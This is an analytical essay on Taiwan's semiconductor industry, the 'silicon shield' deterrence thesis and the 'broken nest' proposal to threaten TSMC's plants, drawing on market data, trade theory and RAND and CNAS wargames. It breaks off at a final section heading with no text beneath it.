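# The silicon shield and proposals to destroy Taiwan's chip plants in an invasion

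## Taiwan's chip plants and who depends on them

Taiwan, an island of about 23 million people that the People's Republic of China claims as its territory, makes most of the world's most advanced computer chips. Nearly all of them come from one company, TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), which manufactures chips to other firms' designs. The journalist Craig Addison's phrase "silicon shield" refers to the thesis that dependence on these chips deters China from attacking the island. In 2021, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed the "broken nest", a plan to deter an invasion by ensuring that it would do China serious harm, above all by threatening to destroy TSMC's plants. Both arguments depend on what those plants do and how hard they would be to replace.

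### From design to package

The first step in making a chip is designing it, which companies such as Nvidia, Apple and AMD do without owning chip factories. Taiwan has a modest share of chip design, which its Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) forecast at 18.7% for 2025, according to Tung (2026) in *Taiwan at the Core*. American firms took more than 90% of the revenue of the ten largest design companies that year. Tung represents Taiwan's government in Singapore and has a reason to stress the island's importance, though most of the book's figures come from ITRI and the market researcher TrendForce.

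The designer sends the finished pattern to a fab, a factory that makes chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. Machines there lay a film on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive material and project the circuit pattern onto it through a mask, a step called photolithography. Other machines etch away the unprotected film and drive foreign atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Repeating these steps many times builds billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, and later rounds add the copper wiring that connects them. The chips are then tested electrically to find the ones that work.

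The next step is packaging, in which a plant cuts the wafer into single chips, or dies, and encloses each in a protective housing with contacts to the outside. For ordinary chips this is labour-intensive work that many Asian countries do, and ITRI put Taiwan's share of all packaging and testing at 48.1% for 2025. AI processors are harder to package because their makers mount the processor die right next to stacks of very fast memory, so that data can move quickly between the two. The usual method is TSMC's CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). The memory comes mostly from Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States, which ship it to TSMC for assembly, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

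"Leading-edge" chips are those made with the most advanced processes. The industry names each generation of process after a length in nanometres (nm), or billionths of a metre. A smaller number means a newer process, although the number no longer measures any part of the chip. The newest generation on the market in 2026 is 2 nm, while the main AI processors of 2025 used processes between 3 and 5 nm. TSMC is not always the first to sell a new generation. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) reports that Intel and Samsung were selling 2 nm devices in the first quarter of 2026, with TSMC's first due in the third. TSMC's advantage is more in making such chips in huge numbers with few defects.

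Taiwan is losing market share in mature chips, which are made with older processes and used in cars, appliances and industrial machines. TrendForce expects Taiwan's share of mature capacity to fall from 53% in 2021 to 26% in 2030, while China's rises from 22% to 53%. Taiwan's hold on the world's chip supply is increasingly limited to the most advanced chips.

### Why the published shares disagree

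Published figures for Taiwan's share range from about a fifth to more than nine tenths. Liu's *Beyond the Silicon Shield*, a chapter on Taiwan's technology diplomacy that draws on 2023 estimates from the US International Trade Commission, contains both the lowest and the highest. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* has the most recent market count. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, measures TSMC against a much wider market.

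| Chips or work counted | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chipmaking capacity | Taiwan 21% | 2023 estimate | Liu |
| All logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) | Taiwan over a third | 2023 estimate | Liu |
| Logic chips below 10 nm | Taiwan 92% | 2023 estimate | Liu |
| Contract chipmaking | Taiwan 78.6% | 2025 forecast | Tung |
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC 75% | Third quarter of 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
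| Contract chipmaking, packaging firms and makers of their own non-memory chips | TSMC 44% | 2026 forecast | Zeng |
| Capacity at 16 nm and below | Taiwan 68%, falling to 56% | 2021 and 2030 forecast | Tung |
| Capacity from 2 to 6 nm | Taiwan 61% | 2029 forecast | Tung |

The figure of 21% covers every kind of chip, including memory, where South Korea leads, and the mature types that China makes in bulk. TSMC's share is much higher when the count is limited to contract chipmaking, which leaves out companies such as Intel that manufacture their own designs. The contract figures also measure revenue. TSMC charges far more for a wafer of AI processors than a Chinese plant can charge for a wafer of simple controllers, so its share of revenue exceeds its share of wafers. For the second quarter of 2026, TrendForce put TSMC's share of the contract market at 72.5%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's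 market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), and Counterpoint put it at 73%.

TSMC's share also differs from Taiwan's, since the company's revenue includes the output of its plants abroad. The difference is small for now. According to Tung, more than 90% of TSMC's total capacity was in Taiwan as of late 2025, along with an even larger part of its advanced output.

The 92% figure is the one cited most often in debates about the silicon shield, but it is getting old. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, still takes it from a 2021 source. Comparing 92% with the forecast of 56% for 2030 would overstate the decline, because the two figures define advanced chips differently. TrendForce counts everything from 16 nm down as advanced, since that is where the industry moved from flat transistors to raised ones. By that definition, Taiwan's share started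 at 68%.

In a separate analysis of supply in 2025, Epoch AI estimates that TSMC did about 90% of fabrication at 3 to 5 nm, which produces the chips that matter most to AI. If at least nine tenths of that output came from Taiwan, the island made roughly four fifths or more of the world's total. ITRI forecasts a lower share for Taiwan in 2029, at 61%, with the United States at 16%, South Korea at 11%, Japan at 7% and China at 1%. But ITRI assumed that every announced plant would reach full production on schedule, and Intel and Samsung have delayed projects in the United States and Europe, so Taiwan may well keep more than 61%.

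### AI processors and their buyers

Production of AI processors is even more concentrated. Epoch AI finds that TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, including those of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, primarily in Taiwan. The main exception is the Chinese firm Huawei, which lost access to TSMC under American export controls and now builds its Ascend processors through a separate manufacturing chain. Huawei accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. Nobody seems to publish an exact share for Taiwan, as distinct from TSMC, but these figures are consistent with a share near 90%.

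Packaging increases the dependence on Taiwan. TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on how inspectors could verify international AI agreements, finds no current alternative to TSMC's CoWoS packaging at comparable scale or yield. At the end of 2025, TSMC had no advanced packaging plant outside Taiwan, so its Arizona site offers less independence than its size suggests. In July, James (2026) reported in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* that dies for Nvidia's Blackwell processors are made in Arizona and then shipped to Taiwan for packaging. Another groundbreaking at the Arizona site was set for December 4, according to PBS News' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for a high-stakes expansion* (2026). Rival packaging methods exist, including one from Intel, and have attracted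 customers who cannot get enough CoWoS capacity.

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's capacity for CoWoS, a form of advanced packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. The rest of the dies went into phones, personal computers, servers and similar products. A stoppage in Taiwan would therefore hit far more than the AI industry. A country that wanted to replace Taiwan for AI alone would need comparatively few advanced wafers from elsewhere, but almost all of the world's advanced packaging.

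Chips already in production would not cover the shortfall for long. By the same estimates, an AI processor leaves the fab roughly 16 weeks before shipment and is packaged roughly 8 weeks before shipment, so much of the unfinished stock is in Taiwan at any time.

The buyers of Taiwan's best chips are mostly American companies, above all Nvidia, Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. The US military also depends on the plants. Liu cites a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which found TSMC chips in F-35 fighters and secure communications networks.

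### The machine that Taiwan cannot make

Taiwan's plants also depend on foreign suppliers. Their most important import is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which projects circuit patterns onto the wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines at commercial scale. Finer patterns require light of shorter wavelength, and EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, while older deep ultraviolet machines use 193 nm or longer. A single EUV machine can weigh 165 tons. It works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors because air and glass absorb EUV light.

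The United States and several allies restrict exports of EUV machines, so China's chipmakers have to work without them. SMIC, the largest of them, prints its most advanced chips with deep ultraviolet light, exposing the same layer several times to get finer features than a single exposure allows. Each extra exposure adds cost and another chance of a defect. Tung treats this as a structural limit on SMIC's yields and competitiveness, and it explains much of ITRI's forecast of 1% for China.

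Taiwan also depends on American tools to deposit and etch the films, on design software and on Korean memory, and so would anyone who took over its plants. According to Liu, Taiwan runs the most strategically sensitive plants in the system but doesn't control many of its other chokepoints.

### Invasion, blockade and coercion

The dispute over Taiwan goes back to the Chinese civil war. In 1949 the Communist Party founded the People's Republic on the mainland, while the defeated government of the Republic of China withdrew to Taiwan. The People's Republic has never ruled the island. It says it prefers peaceful unification but has not ruled out force. Taiwan has become a democracy with its own armed forces and currency, though only about a dozen states recognise it. The United States recognises the government in Beijing, sells weapons to Taiwan and leaves open whether it would fight for the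 island.

China could invade Taiwan, blockade it or coerce it by means short of war, and each would affect the chip plants differently. In an invasion, Chinese troops would land and try to seize the island, including the plants. In a blockade, ships and aircraft would stop traffic to and from Taiwan without occupying it. The plants might stay intact and run until they used up their chemicals, gases and fuel, but their chips could not leave the island. Coercion short of war could include military exercises near the coast, cyberattacks, trade bans and other pressure to make Taiwan accept political terms. The plants might keep producing chips during such a campaign.

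Even a settlement without fighting could put the plants under Beijing's influence. In *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, Martin, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) described a tabletop exercise they ran at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, with US officials and representatives of industries that use chips. The United States fared badly whether unification was peaceful or contested. A threat to destroy the plants in an invasion has no obvious bearing on peaceful unification, and it is hard to apply to a blockade, since there may be no landing to trigger it.

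### How chips could enter Beijing's decision

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack. Deterrence by denial means convincing the attacker that the attack will fail, for example by deploying mobile missiles that could sink a landing fleet before it reached Taiwan's beaches. In deterrence by punishment, the defender tries to convince the attacker that the consequences would be too severe even if the attack succeeded. A threat to cut off most of China's foreign trade for years after an invasion would be punishment, since it would not stop troops from coming ashore.

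The silicon shield relies on both, since losing Taiwan's chips would hurt China, and foreign armies coming to protect their countries' chip supply would lower its chances of winning. The broken nest plan would leave those chances mostly unchanged and is meant to make victory less valuable.

For Beijing, then, chips could enter the choice between war and peace in five ways:

- Supply loss is what China would lose because chips it still gets from Taiwan would stop coming. It counts against war, and it shrinks as China buys less from Taiwan or makes more at home.
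- Outside intervention is the chance that other countries would fight for Taiwan, partly to keep the plants out of Chinese hands or to keep them running. It also counts against war.
- Capture gain is what China would gain from holding the plants in working order. It counts in favour of war, and it is what the broken nest is meant to remove.
- Deprivation gain is what China would gain because its rivals lost Taiwan's chips, whether or not China could use the plants. Wrecked plants would deliver this as surely as captured ones, so a threat to destroy them does nothing to reduce it.
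- Cost of restraint is what China believes it loses by not attacking and letting present trends continue. A government that expects unification to slip out of reach, or its rivals to pull further ahead in AI while it goes without the best chips, would find waiting more expensive, and the same threatened losses would do less to hold it back.

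## Does China's own need for Taiwan's chips restrain it?

The silicon shield thesis makes two independent claims that people often conflate. One is that China would be deterred from war by the loss of Taiwan's chips, and the other is that it would be deterred because other countries might intervene. In 2024 the online magazine Domino Theory asked scholars, politicians and industry figures about both. They generally agreed that the first was out of date but disagreed about the second. Whether they were right about the first depends on what China still buys from Taiwan and how much losing it would matter to Beijing compared with its other reasons for and against war.

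### Where the thesis came from

The silicon shield thesis began as an argument that America would defend Taiwan. In *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China*, Addison (2000) noted that Taiwan had become the third-largest producer of computer hardware, after the United States and Japan. Addison argued that an attack would stop supplies to companies such as IBM, Dell and Cisco and wipe trillions of dollars off technology shares. The article compared Taiwan to Kuwait, arguing that oil was the main reason a US-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in 1991. Addison therefore considered American intervention "highly probable".

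The article presents China mainly as the country that would have to fear this response. Addison thought that Chinese officers might not see how one ruined fab could upset the world's computer supply, but that President Jiang Zemin, an engineer and former minister of electronics, must see it. The closest the article comes to describing a Chinese stake in Taiwan's chip industry is a mention that Jiang's son was a partner in a Shanghai fab project with a Taiwanese businessman. The Taipei Times (2001) printed a longer version the following May, in which American intervention had become "certain" and China's hands were "tied", but it still did not discuss China losing its own supply of chips. Hsieh (2019) credits Addison's book *Silicon Shield*, published later that year, and a 2009 documentary with the further argument that China would hesitate to damage its own economy.

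Tsai Ing-wen, Taiwan's president from 2016 to 2024, made the phrase much better known, but she used it in only one sentence of her *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Taiwan and the Fight for Democracy* (Tsai, 2021). She called the chip industry a "silicon shield" with which Taiwan could protect itself and others when authoritarian regimes tried to disrupt global supply chains. The essay appeals to democracies to value Taiwan and does not mention China's need for chips.

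The two texts most often cited for the silicon shield offer little support for the idea that China's own dependence restrains it. That idea became plausible as Chinese industry grew. McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, writes that by 2021 both China and the United States relied on Taiwan's chips, so a one-sided dependence had become mutual. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, argued in a 2022 television interview reported by the Taipei Times that TSMC's importance to the Chinese economy was a deterrent, because an invasion would leave the company's plants unable to operate and cause "great economic turmoil" on both sides.

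### Trade and the expectation of trade

The idea that trade discourages war is much older than the chip industry. A country that trades heavily has more to lose by fighting, because war would interrupt trade that benefits it. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) gives Russia as evidence that the volume of trade alone is not a good guide to peace: its energy trade with Europe did not stop it from invading Ukraine in 2022, and afterwards it redirected its exports with manageable disruption.

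The political scientist Dale Copeland offered an explanation for such failures, known as trade-expectations theory. Leaders care less about the trade they have today than about the trade they expect to have in future. A simple version of the reasoning needs three quantities. Let *b* be what a country gains each year while the trade goes on, *c* what it would lose each year if its partner cut it off after it had built its industry around that trade, and *p* its leaders' estimate of the chance that the trade will continue. The value they put on peace, as far as trade is concerned, is then

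*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*.

Suppose that the gain from trade, *b*, is 10 and the loss from being cut off, *c*, is 20. Leaders who are 90% confident that trade will continue value peace at 9 − 2 = 7. If their confidence drops to 30%, the value falls to 3 − 14 = −11. For a country that is a fifth as dependent, the same drop takes the value from 1.4 to −2.2. Heavy dependence thus makes peace more attractive when leaders expect trade to continue, but less attractive when they expect to be cut off. The usual example is Japan, which relied on American oil. After the United States cut off its supply in 1941, Japan went to war within months and seized the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

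China's position in chips has moved closer to what Copeland's theory would class as dangerous. When Addison was writing, China wanted Taiwanese help to build its technology sector and TSMC wanted to expand into China, as the former Taiwanese legislator Jason Hsu told Domino Theory. Beijing had little reason to expect a cut-off. But the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and has changed the rules repeatedly since. Liu's chapter on Taiwan's technology diplomacy connects this with research on "weaponised interdependence", the use of control over a network's hubs to put pressure on others. States under such pressure try to find other suppliers, and export controls have cast doubt on the older assumption that close trade ties bring stability.

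The parallel with Japan is incomplete because Japan could expect to pump oil from a captured field, while a captured chip plant might be useless without foreign machines, parts and software. If so, China's doubts that it could keep buying Taiwan's chips would weaken one of its reasons for keeping the peace without giving it a reason to attack.

### Evidence from past crises and a wargame

Phuong Pham and Melle Scholten tested whether some kinds of trade deter escalation better than others in *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), a peer-reviewed article in the *Review of International Political Economy*. A global value chain is a production process in which several countries each supply a part or a step. An invader who seizes a chip plant does not gain the inputs it needs, which come from companies in other countries, whereas captured farmland or an oil field keeps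 most of its value. Pham and Scholten therefore expected trade through value chains to discourage escalation far more than ordinary trade does.

Pham and Scholten examined all international crises and whether each escalated, using qualitative comparative analysis. This method classifies each case by the conditions present and looks for combinations that regularly accompany the outcome, so it suits causes that work only in combination. Unlike a regression, it indicates the direction of trade's effect on the risk of war but not the size. They conclude that value chains generally promote peace and that reshoring, which means moving production back home, can unintentionally harm it.

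This evidence is relevant to Taiwan, but only indirectly. A sample of crises leaves out the disputes that never became crises, where deterrence may have worked best. Countries joined by dense value chains also tend to be rich, and many are allies, which gives them other reasons to avoid war. Production chains as complex as the one for chips are only a few decades old, so there can't be many crises between major powers that depended on them. Pham and Scholten add a case study of chips in relations between Taipei, Beijing and Washington, but the peace there has other possible explanations, including the American navy and the difficulty of landing an army on the island.

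In *The Chain of Peace*, their summary for the website War on the Rocks, Pham and Scholten emphasize the network behind TSMC more than TSMC itself. They call that network a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together. In their view, what matters is who controls the chokepoints, the inputs that only one firm or country can supply. If TSMC could make leading-edge chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, they argue, China would have an incentive to seize the plants. As it is, China would risk losing Dutch machines, American design software and Japanese chemicals along with the chips.

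But suppliers can only threaten to withhold what they still sell. China can't buy EUV machines now, so a war would take away only its hope of buying them later. It could still lose access to design software, because the United States lifted its restrictions on those exports in July 2025. Pham and Scholten accept much of this. They warn that export controls weaken the deterrent by pushing China towards self-sufficiency, and they recommend narrow controls with expiry dates and clear conditions for removal. They also admit that their advice assumes a risk of war spread over many years. Someone who expected an attack soon, and little danger afterwards, might prefer to keep China's technology behind now.

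In a wargame, the silicon shield delayed the failure of deterrence but made failure more likely in later rounds, according to a preliminary analysis in Keenan Harris's doctoral dissertation, *Taiwanese Silicon Shield* (2026). Harris adapted SIGNAL, an existing experimental game about military posturing and nuclear escalation, by writing new rules for the chip supply chain. The proposed explanation for the result is that dependence raises the stakes, since countries may feel compelled to use force either to secure a concentrated production site or to deny it to others. This explanation combines China's fear for its supply with several other motives, and players risk nothing when they escalate. The result is therefore only a reason to doubt that dependence always encourages caution.

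### What China still buys

Integrated circuits are China's largest import, worth $182 billion in the first four months of 2026 against $101 billion for crude oil, according to Andaman Partners' *China's Imports Hit Record Levels in Early 2026* (2026). Aliyeva's *China has sharply boosted chip imports* (2026) puts the total through May at $238.43 billion, 52.1% more than a year earlier. The number of chips rose by only 8.5%, to 251 billion, so the average price rose by about 40% but was still only about 95 cents. An advanced AI processor sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so nearly all of these chips must be cheap parts for phones, cars, appliances and industrial equipment.

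Taiwan supplied about 36% of China's imported chips as of 2024, according to Domino Theory. At that share, Taiwan's chips would have accounted for roughly $86 billion of China's imports from January to May 2026, though the share may well have changed. The import totals also include many chips that China only packages or tests before sending them abroad again, according to Tom's Hardware's *China claims chip exports nearly doubled* (2026), and customs officials count a chip's full value each time it crosses the border. Losing those re-exported chips would idle Chinese factories and put people out of work, but the shortage for China's own users would be smaller than the import figures suggest.

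The fall in China's share of Taiwan's chip exports does not necessarily mean that China depends less on those chips. According to the data site Voronoi, China and Hong Kong took an average of 57% of Taiwan's exports of chips and data processing units between 2017 and 2022, but only 30.9% in 2025. Over the same period, the American share rose from 4% to 29.7%. These percentages measure how much Taiwan relies on Chinese buyers. American demand for AI hardware has greatly increased Taiwan's exports, so China's share could have fallen even if China had bought as much as before.

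Better evidence of declining dependence comes from China's own production. Chinese plants made 484.3 billion chips in 2025, and after a long expansion of capacity for mature chips, they export what the home market can't absorb, according to Tom's Hardware. In early 2026, China was still importing chips at a rate of about 600 billion a year. It can't simply replace these with domestic chips, because a carmaker that loses a particular controller has to find an equivalent, test it and perhaps redesign the circuit around it. Those problems would be painful for months or a few years, but would ease as Chinese plants learned to make more of the types that Taiwan now supplies.

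China now receives very few of TSMC's most advanced chips, which weakens the argument that fear of losing them restrains it from invading Taiwan. That fear would make more sense if China still received many of them, because the more advanced a chip is, the harder it is for China to replace. MERICS, a German research institute on China, finds that SMIC is roughly five years behind.

American rules on AI processors changed several times in 2026. The United States still bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but in January it began considering, case by case, applications to export Nvidia's H200, a powerful processor from the company's older Hopper generation. About ten Chinese companies, including Tencent and ByteDance, received clearance to buy it, according to Pham and Scholten. Very few chips arrived at first. Li (2026) reports in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China,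 but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July and that officials in both Washington and Beijing were scrutinising the trade.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia also left Chinese data centre sales out of its next quarterly forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). The $2.4 billion was small compared with China's total chip imports, which exceeded $140 billion a quarter earlier in the year. Price is a poor measure of how much the processors mattered to Chinese AI companies, but while the halt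 lasts, a war would not deprive them of any licensed shipments.

Chinese companies can also rent processing power in other countries. On November 16 the US Commerce Department ordered overseas data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries to identify their end users. It also tightened licensing for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (Tang, 2026). Rented processors matter less to the silicon shield than new ones because they are already installed and could keep serving Chinese companies if Taiwan's plants stopped, unless the United States ordered their owners to turn those customers away.

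In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC, China's two most important chip companies, to its own export control list, so Taiwanese companies need government approval to supply them. The two companies therefore already face part of the cut-off that a war would bring.

The large trade in ordinary chips, then, is most of what China could still lose. How much of it would stop depends on the kind of attack. An invasion would probably halt production. In a blockade, Chinese ships would control which cargoes left the island, and Beijing could try to let through chips bound for the mainland while holding back everyone else's. Taiwan could refuse to load them, but its government would be making that choice under pressure, and China might hope to bargain over it.

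### Controls in peacetime and the shock of war

McKinney concludes from this history that the more export controls China faces in peacetime, the smaller the technological shock when it loses all access in a war. (The text calls the two "directly proportional", but the next sentence shows that one falls as the other rises.) A ban stops sales that war would have interrupted, and it gives Chinese companies a reason to design their own chips and buy from Chinese plants, which reduces the harm from later bans. McKinney thinks that people who call for tighter controls have overlooked this.

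The argument is convincing for AI processors, where the November halt left almost no licensed trade to interrupt. It is weaker for mature chips, because China has been expanding its production of these for commercial and political reasons that would exist without American controls. The argument also needs to distinguish controls on chips from controls on the machines that make them, which McKinney does not do. Banning chip sales reduces what China would lose in a war, but banning machine sales can increase that loss by slowing the Chinese plants that would otherwise replace imports. In theory, a government that wanted to maximise China's potential loss would sell it many chips but no chipmaking machines.

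In practice, such a policy would do little to restrain Chinese planners, because they already expect to lose the supply. Within about a year, the H200 was banned, licensed in principle, barely delivered, sold by the billion and then halted, so they would be foolish to rely on the next licence. Pham and Scholten argue that each use of the supply chain as a weapon strengthens China's incentive to stop depending on it. That would take years, since they cite assessments that a working Chinese EUV machine will not arrive before 2030. Beijing seems willing to go without the most advanced chips in the meantime. Kuanchu Chou, a researcher on international political economy, told Domino Theory that China wants self-sufficiency more than it wants the most advanced technology.

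McKinney adds that if China fails to replace foreign chips, export controls may lead it to believe that it can catch up in computing only by taking Taiwan's chip industry. China would then have less reason for restraint and see more to gain from an invasion. The actual gain would depend on what China could do with the captured plants.

### An aim older than the chip industry

Many critics consider China's need for chips irrelevant because Beijing's claim to Taiwan has nothing to do with them. The Communist Party wanted the island long before TSMC existed. The legal scholar Chien-Huei Wu told *Domino Theory* that if China invaded, it would do so out of nationalism or national pride and "not for TSMC". Mark Liu told *The New York Times* in 2023 that semiconductors would neither cause China to invade Taiwan nor stop it from invading. The *Taipei Times* (2023) read this as a rejection of both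 the silicon shield and the idea that TSMC puts Taiwan in danger.

The remark is hard to reconcile with Mark Liu's statement a year earlier that TSMC's role in the Chinese economy was a deterrent. As chairman, he had business reasons for saying both. TSMC benefited if everyone believed that war would ruin its plants, and also if customers and investors stopped thinking of the company as a cause of war. His expertise in the chip industry gave him no special knowledge of how China's leaders weigh a decision to attack.

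McKinney replies that the critics confuse Beijing's reason for wanting Taiwan with its decision whether to attack. Beijing has wanted the island for 75 years but has held off because it has consistently judged that an invasion would do it more harm than good. Chips can affect that judgment even if they aren't why Beijing wants Taiwan, and they have been part of it for about 25 years.

McKinney's reply is logically sound. Suppose Beijing would attack if the value it put on taking Taiwan exceeded all the costs it expected. Losing the chips could change that decision only if the value exceeded the other costs but fell short of the total with the lost chips included. China would attack anyway if nationalism raised the value above that range, and would not attack even without the loss of chips if the likely military losses and sanctions were already prohibitive. The smaller the loss of chips,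 the narrower the range in which it matters. So the critics are wrong to conclude that chips are irrelevant just because the motive is political, but McKinney does not establish that they matter much. McKinney concedes that silicon deterrence works "on the margin" and that its effect is hard to measure.

History gives some reason to think the effect is small. China had already gone roughly half a century without invading Taiwan when it began to depend seriously on Taiwanese chips. Whatever held it back then, such as its weak navy and the prospect of American intervention, probably explains much of its restraint since. China's military is now much stronger, so those older reasons may matter less, but that does not show that its need for chips now restrains it instead.

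McKinney quotes two influential people in China to show that some there do think about chips in these terms. The economist Chen Wenling called in June 2022 for China to seize TSMC to secure its industry, and the columnist Chen Feng described Taiwan's chip industry as a possible "springboard" for China's economic transformation. Both were writing about what China could gain from the plants, not advising restraint for fear of losing their output. The examples therefore answer the claim that nobody in China connects chips with Taiwan's future, but they don't support the idea of a silicon shield.

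The strength of the political motive also varies with circumstances. If a government in Taipei declared formal independence, China's leaders might believe that their own hold on power depended on a military response, and a shortage of controllers for cars and appliances would hardly stop them. Without such pressure to act, waiting would carry less political risk, and the prospect of months of idle electronics factories could reasonably be among the arguments for postponing an attack.

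## Would other countries fight to protect the plants?

The other claim in the silicon shield thesis is that countries that need Taiwan's chips would defend the island, and that Beijing expects them to. When Addison made this argument in 2000, a war would mainly have hurt computer companies and their shareholders. Far more of the world economy depends on Taiwan now. But that dependence deters China only if it makes other countries more willing to fight and China's leaders believe it does. Even if other countries did fight, the war might destroy the plants they had come to save.

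### What a conflict would cost the world

The most recent detailed estimate comes from Bloomberg Economics (2026). In the worst of the scenarios it modelled for Taiwan, a war between the United States and China costs the world $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of output. Its previous estimate, reported by The Columbian in 2024, was $10 trillion. An older study, Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*, covers only a blockade.

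| Source | Scenario | Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics | War between the United States and China | World output falls 9.6% in the first year | China stops exporting its own chips, US-China trade ends, and the fighting stays in the region and non-nuclear |
| Bloomberg Economics | Blockade lasting a year | World output falls 5.3% | No chips leave Taiwan, and the United States and China put 50% tariffs on each other |
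| Rhodium Group | Blockade that stops all of Taiwan's trade | Well over $2 trillion of yearly activity at risk | No sanctions, fighting or knock-on effects |

Rhodium's figure is the value of business that a blockade would interrupt. About $1.6 trillion of it is the revenue of companies that use Taiwan's chips, $565 billion is other trade with Taiwan, and $270 billion is trade with China that would lose its bank financing. Rhodium says in its published note that the total is a minimum and not an estimate of lost GDP. The US State Department shared a Rhodium estimate of $2.5 trillion with European officials in 2022, and investingLive (2022) reported it as "economic losses". Bloomberg's 5.3% comes to nearly $6 trillion, partly because it includes tariffs, falling markets and the effects on suppliers.

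Bloomberg's results depend heavily on the assumption that industries which use chips cut their output in proportion to the shortage. In the war scenario, production outside China falls by 75% for advanced electronics and by 65% for other goods that contain chips. The real fall could be smaller because of stockpiles, or larger because a single missing chip can stop a car from leaving the factory. Bloomberg estimates that world output would fall by more than 15% if every industry that needs chips shut down. For comparison, European car production fell by about 13% in 2021 during that year's chip shortage, and Germany's fell by nearly 20%, according to Rhodium.

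These estimates are rough, but they leave little doubt that a conflict would badly hurt countries far from Taiwan. But the countries that would suffer most are not the ones best able to fight. In Bloomberg's war scenario, output falls by 23% in South Korea, 14.7% in Japan and 10.9% in the European Union, but by only 6.6% in the United States, which would have to do most of the fighting. Europe could offer little military help. In an exercise that Szatkowski and Manea (2025) describe, European decision-makers faced a Taiwan crisis and Russian pressure at the same time. American forces gave priority to Asia, which left Europe to deter Russia with limited forces.

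### Dependence can be a reason to give in

Countries that need Taiwan's chips might fight to protect the supply, or they might let China have the island if that seemed the quickest way to restore it. The RAND exercise, which Martin and colleagues completed in 2022, best illustrates the second possibility. The players worked first in three groups, representing the executive branch, Congress and industry, and then together. RAND's staff scripted what China, Taiwan and the rest of the world did. In both scenarios, China demanded unification in 2025, began inspecting all cargo to and from Taiwan, and banned exports of high-end chips to the United States.

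In one scenario, Taiwan agreed to unify after a year of debate, and China took over the plants without interrupting production. The industry players wanted to keep buying from the plants and saw hasty action by Washington as the main threat to their business. The government players wanted to restrict dealings with plants under Communist Party control, but their proposals would all have taken years to reduce American dependence.

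In the other scenario, Taiwan refused to unify but asked the United States not to intervene. It also stopped exporting high-end chips to anyone, hoping to satisfy Beijing without singling out Washington. China then cut the island's fuel imports until the plants shut down. The industry players, who had wanted to be left alone in the first scenario, asked the government to ration the remaining chips. Martin and colleagues concluded that the United States, if it did not go to war, could either stop supporting Taiwan so that production could resume under Chinese control, or accept an economic depression. They estimated that the United States and its allies would need two to five years to replace Taiwan's output, even on optimistic assumptions.

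The exercise can't show whether the United States would fight, because RAND excluded war from the start. Some players looked for military options anyway, even in the scenario where Taiwan had agreed to unify. But the exercise gives a reason to doubt that more dependence on Taiwan's chips always means more protection. Martin and colleagues suggest that Taiwan's dominance in chips may have made it more vulnerable, since China can threaten to cut off the rest of the world's supply.

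A simple comparison shows when dependence favours fighting. Let *V* be what the United States would gain by defending Taiwan, leaving aside its own chip supply, and let *W* be the cost of the war. Let *L* be its loss if Taiwan's chips stopped coming. Finally, let *f* be the chance of keeping the supply by fighting and *g* the chance of keeping it by giving in. The United States does better by fighting if

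*V* − *W* + (*f* − *g*)*L* > 0.

Dependence on Taiwan's chips, *L*, is a reason to fight only if fighting is more likely than giving in to keep the chips coming. Suppose that *L* is 10. If the chance of keeping the chips is 60% with fighting and 20% without, dependence adds 4 (10 × 0.4) to the case for war. If those chances are reversed, it subtracts 4. In that case, building enough plants elsewhere to halve *L* would reduce the subtraction to 2 and make the United States more willing to defend Taiwan.

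China might also disrupt the plants in a way that gave other countries no clear reason to use force. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explored this in an April 2021 game with 30 participants from government, industry and civil society. CNAS's *When the Chips Are Down* (2022) describes teams representing the United States, China and Taiwan. In the scenario, three TSMC plants stopped work for two months after engineers found corrupted code, and nobody could tell whether the cause was a software failure or a cyberattack. Each team then chose diplomatic, economic, military and other actions over four turns, each representing a year. The organisers judged the results with a simple model of the chip industry that tracked output, demand, company finances, technology and public opinion.

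The game was about how China could gain influence over the plants without starting a war. CNAS ran it once and described the outcome as merely indicative. The scenario still shows a gap in the silicon shield, because an American president would find it hard to justify a war over corrupted code of unknown origin.

### Whether fighting could save the plants

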